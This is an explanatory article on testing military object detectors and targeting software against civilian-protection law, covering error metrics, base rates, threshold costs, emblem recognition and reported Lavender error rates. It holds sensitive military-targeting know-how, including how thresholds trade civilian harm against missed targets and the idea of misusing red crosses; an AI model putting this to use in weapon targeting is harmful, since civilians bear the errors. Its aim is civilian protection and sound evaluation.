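# Testing military object-detection systems against civilian-protection requirements

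## What a military object detector does and what the law asks of its users

Military object detectors are programs that find and label vehicles, buildings and people in camera, thermal or radar images. Armed forces use them to search more footage than their analysts could watch, to keep weapons pointed at a target and, in some systems, to pick the target. The older name for the technology is automatic target recognition (ATR), and engineers have applied AI methods to it since the 1980s (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*). The usual design today is a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise objects from example images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it.

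Some of a detector's mistakes can kill. If it labels a farmer's lorry as an army truck and nobody corrects the label, a missile may hit the lorry. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand real incidents and was written for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. It points out that precision-guided munitions do not protect civilians whom an attacker has mistaken for a military target. Testing a detector for civilian protection means finding out how often it makes such mistakes and whether its users would notice them in time.

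### From image to attack

A surveillance drone might patrol a road used by both an army and local civilians, with an onboard detector that flags military trucks. The detector receives each camera image as a grid of numbers, searches it for regions that resemble the trucks in its training images, and discards the rest. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic three-step design for radar images, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. A fast pass removes empty background, a closer analysis separates likely targets from natural clutter, and a classifier identifies what remains. A neural network locates and classifies objects in one process.

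For each object that remains, the detector outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label such as "military truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector shows the operator a flag. With a threshold of 0.6, the operator sees a flag for a truck that scored 0.83 but not for one that scored 0.55, even though the software located both.

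A score of 0.83 can safely be read as an 83 percent chance that the object is a military truck only if somebody has checked, on labelled images like those the drone will capture, that about 83 percent of flags with this score are correct. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, warns that choosing a particular threshold does not guarantee a particular level of performance on new data.

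The flag then goes to a human operator, who often has less information to check it with than the detector had. In the same chapter's example, the detector works on 14-bit images at 120 frames per second while the human watches 8-bit video at 30. Limited bandwidth may also cut down the target report, which gives the object's position, its possible categories and their estimated probabilities. If the operator accepts the flag, it goes with other intelligence to a commander, who may order an attack.

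The harm a wrong flag can do depends on the detector's place in this chain. Many detectors only cue an analyst. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes an official's demonstration of how the Pentagon's Maven Smart System identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. People can reject a wrong flag at that point if they have the time and evidence to recognise it.

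Other detectors repeatedly locate a target that a person has already chosen, such as a truck, so that a weapon stays aimed at it. Here the position of the box matters as much as the label. Karlson and colleagues fed box positions from a detector to a simulated gun turret, with stationary targets at 500 to 3,000 metres, and concluded that the detector was a significant source of targeting error. The box can also end up on the wrong vehicle. Lewis and Ilachinski describe such swaps, in which forces lose the threat vehicle they were tracking and track a civilian one instead.

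In a weapon that selects targets itself, the detector's flag can trigger an attack without anyone reviewing it. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's directive on the subject, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

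### Four outcomes and three measures

Suppose an evaluator runs the road detector on images of 1,100 vehicles, of which 100 are known to be military trucks and 1,000 are known to be civilian. Flagging a military truck counts as a hit, and failing to flag one counts as a miss. Flagging a civilian vehicle is a false alarm, and not flagging one is a correct rejection.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
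| Military trucks | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 20 false alarms | 980 correct rejections | 1,000 |

Recall, which ATR engineers also call the probability of detection, is the share of military trucks that the detector finds (90 of 100, or 90 percent). The false-alarm rate is the share of non-target objects that it flags (20 of 1,000, or 2 percent). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (90 of 110, or about 82 percent).

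Recall and the false-alarm rate each describe one row of the table. Precision combines both rows, so it changes with the mix of traffic. On a road where military trucks make up a smaller share of the vehicles than in this test, a larger share of the flags will be wrong, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. An advertised precision of 82 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be correct on any particular road.

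None of these figures is very informative alone. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a detector that flagged every pixel would find 100 percent of targets. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also hits. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm at every threshold. The curve describes performance on one test set and, as the chapter stresses, does not predict performance on different kinds of data.

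The error that directly endangers civilians is a false alarm if the detector looks for targets and a miss if it looks for civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski propose detectors of the second kind, which would alert operators to people who wander into a target area after planning has finished, or to a red cross or red crescent that everyone has overlooked. An evaluator would want very high recall from such a system and could tolerate many false alarms, as long as operators still paid attention to the alerts.

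Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because engineers use different denominators. The textbook chapter lists rates per megapixel, per image frame, per square kilometre, per hour or other time interval, and per square degree of the sensor's view. In video, one rock can produce 30 false alarms a second, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count one mistake or thirty. Rates per unit of area can also be hard to verify. To confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, an evaluator would have to identify the objects across an area nearly the size of Connecticut. The 2 percent in the table avoids both problems by counting vehicles, but it leaves out false alarms on bushes, sheds and patches of warm ground.

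The choice of scoring rule can change a detector's results considerably. An evaluator must decide how closely the detector's box has to match the true one for a detection to count as correct. Evaluators usually measure this match by intersection-over-union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Karlson and colleagues report average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On a drone dataset, average precision was 90.74 percent when the required overlap was 0.5 and 76.21 percent when it was 0.75.

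A different scoring choice matters more for civilians. Many armies drive trucks that private firms also buy, so evaluators must decide whether flagging the civilian version counts as a hit or a false alarm. *Definitions and Performance Measures* leaves this decision to each project and mentions a "don't care" class, whose members don't affect the score. That class is sensible for objects such as calibration boards. But if an evaluator put civilian trucks of a military model in it, the reported false-alarm rate would fall while the danger to their drivers stayed the same.

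### What the law of war requires

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It bound 169 states by April 2010, according to the official text from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, though it accepts many of the same duties as customary law.

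The first duty is distinction. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

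A detector's labels do not correspond exactly to this test. An army truck usually meets the test by its nature. A bakery van that carries ammunition may meet it by its use, and may be a civilian object again next week. An army ambulance looks much like other army trucks but has special protection. A label describes what an object looks like, but its legal status also depends on what people are doing with it, so even a detector with no errors would leave part of the question to someone with other information.

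Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. For the road detector, these duties bear on whether an operator looks again before acting on a flag, and whether anyone can still call off the strike when a better image arrives.

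Proportionality applies even when the detector correctly identifies a military target. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker may expect incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the detector correctly flags a military truck that has stopped beside a full bus, a strike on the truck may still be unlawful. A detector that detects only trucks does not help the commander judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

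Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house, a school or a place of worship. A type of lorry that both soldiers and hauliers drive fits that description less clearly than a school does, so a lawyer might dispute whether the presumption covers it. Article 50 still applies to the driver if the driver's status is in doubt.

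In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon asserted that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status (Lieber Institute, *2023 DoD Manual Revision: A Commentary on the Amendments*, 2023). The Pentagon argued that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix fighters with civilians and so put more civilians at risk. In July 2023 it reversed its position on these presumptions. Commanders and other decision-makers must now presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives (Lieber Institute, *2023 DoD Manual Revision: The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*).

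On its face this covers every kind of object, including the lorry. But the Manual gives the Defense Department's views, not necessarily those of the whole US government, as the department's General Counsel noted in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Lawfare pointed to an Army legal deskbook that recognised no American legal duty to presume objects civilian and instead called for commanders to act in good faith on the information they had.

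None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. They do not specify how much uncertainty counts as doubt, or set a detector score, such as 0.6, that removes it. Article 51 bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The ban would presumably cover a weapon that relied on a sufficiently bad detector, but the article does not specify how bad the detector would have to be. The duties fall on states and on the people who plan and decide on attacks. Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

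Test results therefore matter to the law indirectly. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. A commander who knew that the detector flagged 2 percent of civilian vehicles, and on what kind of road the evaluator had measured this, would be better able to answer than one who knew only that the software had "passed".

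### Who tests, and when

Testing normally happens in stages. The developer tests first, usually on images from its own collection, and adjusts the detector along the way. Government testers then test it during development. They can run it on an independent test set, which consists of labelled images the developer has never seen, and vary conditions such as weather, viewing angle and terrain. The last stage before fielding is the operational test, in which the soldiers who will use the drone fly it under realistic conditions and act on the detector's flags. This is the only stage where testers see the whole chain at work, including the operator with the poorer picture.

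Testing is separate from development for a commercial reason. *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats ATR as a product whose sellers describe it in the best possible terms, so buyers must arrange independent tests to learn whether it meets the requirements. According to the chapter, even these tests cannot be perfectly fair. One competitor may have built the sensor and tuned its detector to it, and another may have influenced the choice of test site, targets or performance requirements.

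## Turning civilian protection into requirements that can be tested

Independent testers need specific requirements, but the duties in Additional Protocol I are too general to test against. For example, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not specify which objects a system must recognise, from what distance, or how accurately. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, proposes asking whether the military can prove that a particular system, in a particular context, does its task consistently with the law, rather than whether an AI can be trustworthy. Callahan works for Scale AI, a vendor that stands to gain from more testing, but some legal writers reach a similar position. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that once an army uses AI in targeting, its duty to verify targets includes making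 sure that the AI is accurate and reliable.

### From a duty to a requirement

An evaluator can turn the duty to protect civilians into a test in five steps: state the system's intended use and its limits, list the target classes and protected classes, list the harmful confusions between them, rank the confusions by severity, and write a measurable requirement for each serious one.

Suppose the drone with the road detector watches a road that 1,000 vehicles use each day, 20 of them military trucks and 980 civilian. At the error rates in the earlier table (90 percent recall and 2 percent false alarms), the detector would find 18 of the trucks on an average day and wrongly flag about 20 civilian vehicles.

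The statement of intended use might say that the drone watches this road with a colour camera from 1,000 to 2,000 metres away, in daylight and dry weather, and that an analyst reviews every flag. It should also rule out uses such as flying at night or in snow, watching town centres, and letting a flag release a weapon without review. Callahan makes the same point about test data, noting that a system for maritime targeting needs different test scenarios from one for planning in dense cities.

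The statement should also specify the kind of war. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that software for checking targets for nearby civilians would not suit a war with China, which might involve tens of thousands of targets a day. A defence official told the magazine that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk. Both may be right, and in either case the evaluator needs to know how many flags an hour the analyst will have to check.

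The target class definition should list the truck models and specify whether they have canvas covers, trailers or loads. The evaluator should base the protected classes on the law and local traffic, since the developer's training images may leave some of them out. For this road, they would include cars, buses, civilian lorries, ambulances, aid vehicles and people on foot. Aid vehicles need a separate entry because they may look more military than ordinary civilian vehicles. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that aid workers, like soldiers, often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles.

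The evaluator then pairs each class with the mistakes that matter and ranks them.

| On the road | Detector's error | Possible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, or lorry carrying passengers | Flags it as a military truck | Attack on many civilians | Highest |
| Ambulance, civilian or army | Flags it as a military truck | Attack on patients and medics | Highest |
| Civilian lorry with only a driver | Flags it as a military truck | Attack on a civilian | High |
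| Person walking near a real military truck | Gives no alert | Death of a bystander nobody had noticed | High |
| Military truck | Misses it | Lost target, possible danger to friendly troops | Cost to the mission |
| Military truck | Names the wrong model | Usually little | Low |

How serious an error is does not depend on how often it occurs. If 5 of the 980 civilian vehicles were ambulances and the detector flagged every one, its overall false-alarm rate would rise by about half a percentage point. A detector could therefore flag every ambulance and still meet a requirement that treats civilian vehicles as a single group.

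In the last step, the evaluator gives each requirement a class, a condition, a rate and a confidence level. "The detector shall reliably distinguish military from civilian vehicles" has only a vague class, so two honest testers could disagree about whether a detector met it. The confidence level describes the strength of the test and is unrelated to the detector's confidence scores. At 95 percent, a detector whose true error rate is above the limit should pass no more than one time in twenty.

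US rules allow such requirements. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how testers will tailor further measures to the system and its mission. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of potential errors, but the manual doesn't specify which errors to prioritize.

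### Two opposite errors

Between 2006 and 2008, US and international forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept climbing. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute this to the US military's mistaken belief that civilians came to harm when they were close to a valid target. In about half of the cases, forces had attacked civilians they misidentified as the target, and measures to protect bystanders did little to prevent these mistakes.

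A detector can contribute to both. It can flag a civilian lorry as a military truck, or it can correctly flag a military truck without any person or software detecting the family walking past it. The evaluator needs requirements for both errors, because a detector with no false alarms could still miss the family.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose an alert for people who wander into a target area, which addresses the second error. In recent US operations, one of the leading causes of civilian harm was that such "transient civilians" arrived undetected, on foot or in vehicles. Operators often noticed them too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon somewhere safer. Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments and lose sight of the surroundings. In Afghanistan, some forces learned to switch back to a wider view before deciding to attack. The proposed software would watch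 the surroundings automatically.

A requirement for this alert should include a time limit, because a warning that arrives after the last chance to abort is useless. It should also specify the camera view, because a detector that receives only the operator's zoomed-in picture will miss people outside the frame, just as the operator does. The alert can cover only people visible to the sensor. Lewis and Ilachinski describe civilians inside buildings and vehicles whom neither soldiers nor sensors had observed, so operators can't treat the absence of an alert as proof that a place is empty.

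Palantir, which makes software for the Pentagon's Maven system, says it already has a similar function. One of its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its targeting software can track "transient civilian presences" that users might otherwise miss. This is the company's own description, and the article gives no error rates.

### What an image can and cannot show

A camera can record shape, size, colour and movement, and a thermal camera can record heat, so an evaluator can reasonably require a detector to distinguish an army truck from a bus or to find a red cross on a white roof. But many of the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful are not visible in the image.

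One such fact is who uses a building. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) discusses strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A data centre that materially supports military intelligence or targeting may be a military objective, but the public record did not establish that these did. A picture of the roof would look the same whether they did or not. ICT4Peace notes that the law does not allow an attacker to strike first and determine the building's function later, so the attacker has to find out beforehand from other sources.

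Whether a person is taking part in hostilities can be just as hard to see. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used and thought they might be planting a bomb. There was no urgent need to shoot, so the crew moved to a different angle and saw that the two were children, which settled the question. If they had been adults, the crew might still have needed to know whether they were burying a bomb or mending a drain, and a label such as "person digging" would have been correct in both cases. A detector might also learn to recognise signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white flag, but it can't establish what a person intends, and a fighter too badly wounded to fight may make no gesture.

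Callahan describes a surveillance system watching a convoy of commercial pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Callahan recommends testing the system against thousands of ambiguous scenarios to validate that it can distinguish military targets from protected vehicles. This makes sense if the fighters' trucks differ visibly, such as by having a mounted gun. If the trucks look identical, more test images won't help, because no detector could separate them by appearance. The evaluator should then require that the detector leave them unlabelled and that someone else supply the missing information.

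That information also has weaknesses. US planners check proposed targets against a No Strike List of certain civilian facilities around the world, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it can be out of date. Palantir's engineers suggest adding sources such as phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. These could reveal that a family has moved into an empty house, which the detector's image of the house would not show. An evaluator would have to test these sources separately.

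### Doubt as a reason to withhold a flag

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume civilian status in certain cases of doubt. A detector has no legal duties, but its developers can make it withhold a flag when the visual evidence is poor. The crudest way is to raise the confidence threshold. A more useful design adds a third output, "unidentified vehicle", for vehicles that are too small in the image, partly hidden or similar to two classes.

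Suppose the detector scores each label separately and gives a vehicle 0.65 as a military truck and 0.60 as a civilian lorry. With a threshold of 0.6 and no other rule, the operator sees a flag for a military truck. If the developers also require a gap of at least 0.3 between the two scores, the operator sees "unidentified vehicle" and can send the drone round for another look, much as the helicopter crew did. To test the rule, an evaluator could collect images of vehicles that trained analysts could not identify by eye but whose identity is known from other records, and count how often the detector still flags one as military.

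Leaving doubt to the operator is risky because operators may have very little time to consider it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, and that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their campaign against Iran. The US figure averages about 340 targets a day. At that pace, an operator is less likely to check carefully a flag that the detector should have withheld.

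Withholding reduces hits, as a higher threshold does, so the evaluator should count withheld military trucks as misses. Operators must also understand that "unidentified" does not mean "civilian". The transient-civilian alert should follow the opposite rule and warn the operator when the software can't tell whether a shape beside the truck is a person or a bush.

A confidence score does not measure the probability that an attack is lawful. Even if testers have checked the scores against labelled images, a score of 0.95 shows only that the object is very probably a military truck. The truck would probably get much the same score if prisoners of war were hidden under its canvas or a school stood behind it. A low score doesn't make an attack unlawful either, because a commander may already know what the truck is, having followed it from its barracks.

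### The dispute over protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are among the few signs of legal protection that a camera can record. An April 2026 article in Just Security argued that US testing procedures neglect them. According to the article, the Defense Department has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article proposes pass/fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present.

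The main published rules support the narrow version of this claim. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and legal review. Senior officials must also verify, before development of certain autonomous weapons begins, that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Neither the directive nor Manual 5000.101 mentions emblems. The manual's explanation of system safety gives examples of unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems" but does not mention civilians. The directive might not cover the road detector, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It would not apply to a drone without missiles, even if the drone's flags led to strikes by other aircraft, though the manual still could.

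It is harder to establish that US forces do not test for emblems at all. The directive's legal reviews must address the law of war, which protects the emblems, and the manual calls for independent test data that represent real operations, so a conscientious tester could include ambulances on either ground. Individual programmes write their own requirements, and the Department of Defense also has a guidebook for earlier stages of testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine of April 2026 has new content on reducing civilian harm, but the document is not public. The rules may also change soon. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update some of its policy. Just Security writes that emblems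 "appear to be absent from training sets", but gives no data from any military training set.

The best-known objection is that if detectors never flagged a vehicle with a red cross, an enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Just Security accepts this risk and argues that one side's crime does not release the other from its duty to protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski also acknowledge that an emblem does not prove a site is protected, because the site may have lost its protection or someone may be using the emblem illegally. Their proposed emblem alert is less drastic than Just Security's test because it leaves people to decide what the emblem means. They say Australian forces have shown in field experiments that such an alert is useful.

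The alert works better when the emblem is misused, because an analyst can investigate a suspicious red cross. Just Security's version gives more protection when the analyst is too busy to investigate. A detector could combine the two by showing an emblem alert instead of the target flag, which an analyst could override for a stated reason.

Emblems can also be hard to see. Lewis and Ilachinski note that infrared targeting pods make it difficult to tell colours apart, so a painted red cross may disappear from the picture. *A next generation protective emblem* explains that protected sites and vehicles can already use markings visible in infrared, as well as lights, radio signals and radar beacons. A road detector with only a colour camera would not receive the radio or radar signals. Just Security favours testing for the existing emblems first, arguing that the proposed new ones would be technically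 hard to adopt widely.

The broadest objection to emblem recognition is that most civilians carry no emblem. Aid organisations use many different logos, many of which are not the emblems protected by the Geneva Conventions, and a farmer's lorry has no markings at all. Emblem recognition would not help the farmer, and it could even hurt him if operators came to assume that unmarked vehicles were legitimate targets. Just Security itself presents emblem recognition only as an achievable first step, which seems fair provided that the evaluator also limits false alarms for unmarked vehicles.

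### Three requirements for the road detector

The evaluator of the road detector could now write the following three requirements. They apply in daylight and dry weather, at 1,000 to 2,000 metres, and the evaluator must show with 95 percent confidence, on an independent test set, that the detector meets each one.

1. The detector flags no more than 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military trucks.
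2. When a vehicle displays a red cross, red crescent or red crystal that is at least 20 pixels wide in the image, the detector withholds the truck flag and shows an emblem alert for at least 99 percent of such vehicles.
3. When a person on foot comes within 100 metres of a flagged truck, the detector alerts the operator within two seconds of the person's entering the camera's view, for at least 95 percent of such people.

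The numbers are provisional, and choosing the permitted rates is a separate decision. The first requirement protects the driver of the unmarked lorry, the second protects the ambulance crew, and the third protects people near a correctly identified truck. Without the 20-pixel minimum width, the developer could blame any failure on a distant or blurred emblem, and the tester could choose only large, clean ones. Narrower emblems still need tests, so that operators know when they cannot rely on the alert.

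A detector that flagged nothing would meet the first requirement perfectly, so the army would keep an ordinary performance requirement beside these three, for instance that the detector finds at least 90 percent of military trucks. Software that sounded an alert every second would catch everybody, so the third requirement also needs a limit on false alerts per hour. The evaluator can set that limit only after watching how many false alerts the analysts tolerate before they stop looking. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects such revisions because technical measures of a system's performance may not directly reflect how well it works in operations.

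## Setting an acceptable error rate

The 2 percent limit on false alarms in the first requirement was provisional. Suppose the developer has since retrained the road detector, which now flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles and still finds 90 percent of military trucks. Whether that is good enough depends on the traffic, what happens after a wrong flag, and the standard of acceptable error, which lawyers, roboticists and humanitarian organisations disagree about.

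### What "99 percent accurate" leaves out

On a day with 20 military trucks and 980 civilian vehicles, the detector finds 18 of the trucks and wrongly flags about 10 civilian vehicles. It classifies about 988 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so the developer can truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. But its precision is about 65 percent, so an analyst who trusted all 28 flags would mistake about 10 civilian vehicles for military trucks.

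Suppose the enemy then learns about the drone and moves most of its trucks at night, so that only 2 of the day's 1,000 vehicles are military. The detector finds 1.8 of them on average and still flags about 10 civilian vehicles. Its precision drops to about 15 percent, although its accuracy is still 99 percent. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99.8 percent accurate on that road, because it would be right about all 998 civilian vehicles.

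What changed is the base rate, the share of all objects met in use that really belong to the target class. It fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

For the busier military traffic, this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or 65 percent. An evaluator can also use the formula to find the false-alarm rate needed for a given share of correct flags. If the army wants nine flags in ten to be correct, and recall stays at 90 percent, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.2 percent with 20 military trucks a day. With 2 trucks a day, it has to be about 0.02 percent, or one civilian vehicle in 5,000, and only a very large test could confirm a rate that low.

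Precision tends to be higher on test sets than in use because test sets contain a larger share of targets. In the earlier test, 100 of the 1,100 vehicles were military trucks, a base rate of 9 percent. The retrained detector would reach 90 percent precision on that test set, against 65 percent on the road and 15 percent once the enemy had switched to driving at night. The army therefore needs a traffic count from the place where it will use the detector, and a new one whenever the traffic changes, which happens often in a war. Civilians may abandon a road, or crowd onto it after someone blows up a bridge elsewhere.

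### Errors per what?

Even with the traffic held constant, the same ten false flags can look alarming or trivial, depending on how the error rate is calculated. Suppose the drone films for ten hours at 30 images a second, searches 100 square kilometres, and keeps each wrongly flagged vehicle in view for five seconds. Suppose also that analysts reject eight of the ten false flags and accept all 18 correct ones, and that the army attacks every vehicle whose flag they accept.

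| Denominator | Error rate on the same day | How a developer could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicle | 1 percent | Include many small cars, which nobody would confuse with a truck |
| Civilian lorry | 10 percent, if there are 98 lorries and they draw all the false flags | Leave out the lorries most like military trucks |
| Image | 0.14 percent | Film more empty road |
| Square kilometre | 0.1 | Search more empty land |
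| Hour | 1 | Fly when traffic is light |
| Attack | 10 percent | Count attacks on targets that were never in doubt |

The top two rows differ in which objects they count as possible sources of error. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a US Air Force thesis, divides false alarms by the number of objects that could be confused with the target. This is the stricter practice because correctly ignoring a dissimilar object, such as a motorcycle, doesn't lower the rate. Higdon also defines the rate per unit of area for a given density of confusable objects. Without the density, 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre could describe a good detector over a town or a poor one over a desert.

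The error rate per hour is useful for deciding how many analysts to employ, but it falls at quiet times even if the detector gets no better. The rate per attack is closest to what civilians experience, but it is a poor measure of the detector because it includes the analysts' corrections and falls if the army attacks more easy targets. If the army struck 180 more vehicles inside a known military base, the rate would drop from 2 wrong attacks in 20 to 2 in 200, even though the same two civilian vehicles had been hit.

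These rates don't describe the risk to any one driver. If every trip carried an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, someone who drove past the drone once a day for a year would have a 97 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The detector may flag the same old green lorry every morning and never flag a white van. The lorry's driver would face far more danger than the average suggests, so an evaluator should count distinct vehicles as well as trips and report which types receive the most false flags.

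### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

The army can reduce false alarms without retraining the detector if it raises the detection threshold. The figures below are invented, but they show a typical pattern in which each further cut in false alarms leads to more missed trucks. The two columns on the right convert the errors into a daily cost, which the next paragraph explains.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Trucks missed a day | Civilian vehicles flagged a day | Cost if a false flag costs 1 | Cost if a false flag costs 10 |
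|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 0.4 | 49 | 53 | 494 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 1% | 2 | 9.8 | **30** | 118 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.3% | 4 | 2.9 | 43 | **69** |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.05% | 8 | 0.5 | 80 | 85 |
| Detector off | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Each row is a point on the detector's ROC curve. Raising the threshold can never increase recall, but its effect on precision is harder to predict, as Karlson and colleagues point out. Precision usually rises, but if the highest-scoring vehicle of the day is a civilian lorry, a very high threshold leaves the analyst with a single, incorrect flag.

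To choose a row, the army can assign a cost to each kind of error and add up the costs for a day:

daily cost = (trucks missed × cost of a miss) + (civilian vehicles flagged × cost of a false flag)

Suppose a missed truck carries a penalty of 10 points and a false flag carries 1, because an analyst will almost certainly reject the false flag after a minute's work. The best threshold, meaning the one with the lowest total penalty, is then 0.6. If the penalty for a false flag rises to 10 points, the best threshold is 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 prevents about seven false flags on civilian vehicles a day but misses two more trucks, so it is worthwhile once the penalty for a false flag exceeds about 3 points.

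A change in staffing can raise the penalty for a false flag tenfold, even if nobody's moral outlook changes. The penalty is mainly the harm from a mistaken attack multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. If rested analysts let through 1 false flag in 100 and exhausted ones let through 1 in 10, each false flag becomes ten times as dangerous, and the threshold that suited the rested analysts is too low. The threshold should also be higher when targets are rarer. With 2 military trucks a day instead of 20, the threshold with the lowest total penalty is 0.75, even if the penalty for a false flag stays at the original 1 point.

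If a false flag carries a penalty of 1,000 points, perhaps because the flag releases a weapon without review, the best option in the table is to switch the detector off. A threshold of 0.9 would still produce one false flag every two days, and the total penalty would be 570 points a day, compared with 200 without a detector.

Somebody has to set the detection threshold, and any setting implies a relative weight for a civilian's life and a lost truck. An army that picks 0.6 over 0.75 accepts between three and four extra false flags for each extra truck it finds. Many people will object to this comparison. The law of war contains no such ratio, and an attack does not become lawful because it uses the threshold with the lowest weighted total in a table. Writing the weights down lets a lawyer or a minister dispute them. Otherwise the developer may decide the matter by leaving the threshold at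 its default value.

### The error rate reported for Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an investigation into how the Israeli military selected people to attack in Gaza. According to the article, the army knowingly accepted that about 10 percent of the people it had marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The claim comes from unnamed intelligence officers, some of whom had used the targeting system.

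Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as machine-learning software that scores Gaza's residents on their suspected likelihood of belonging to an armed group, apparently using surveillance data. A person's score may rise if they are in a chat group with a suspected militant or change phones often. Lavender is not an image detector, but like the road detector it has a threshold, which officers reportedly set.

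The officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff judged that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then authorised the system's sweeping use. The reported 10 percent error is a share of the people flagged, so it corresponds to a precision of 90 percent, not a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

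The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. If one in ten was a mistake, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Those mistakes are 10 percent of the people marked, but divided by the roughly 2.3 million residents of Gaza they give a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 percent, which on its own would make the system look much more accurate.

There is reason to think that the true error rate was higher than 10 percent. One senior officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets, and the sample could not show the error rate at that threshold. The definition of a correct answer is also doubtful. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing, and another source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition,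 they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The sample would also have missed errors at the next step, such as a strike on a relative to whom a militant had given his phone. The same officer said that this happened often.

Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that checking each junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time in a war. The senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

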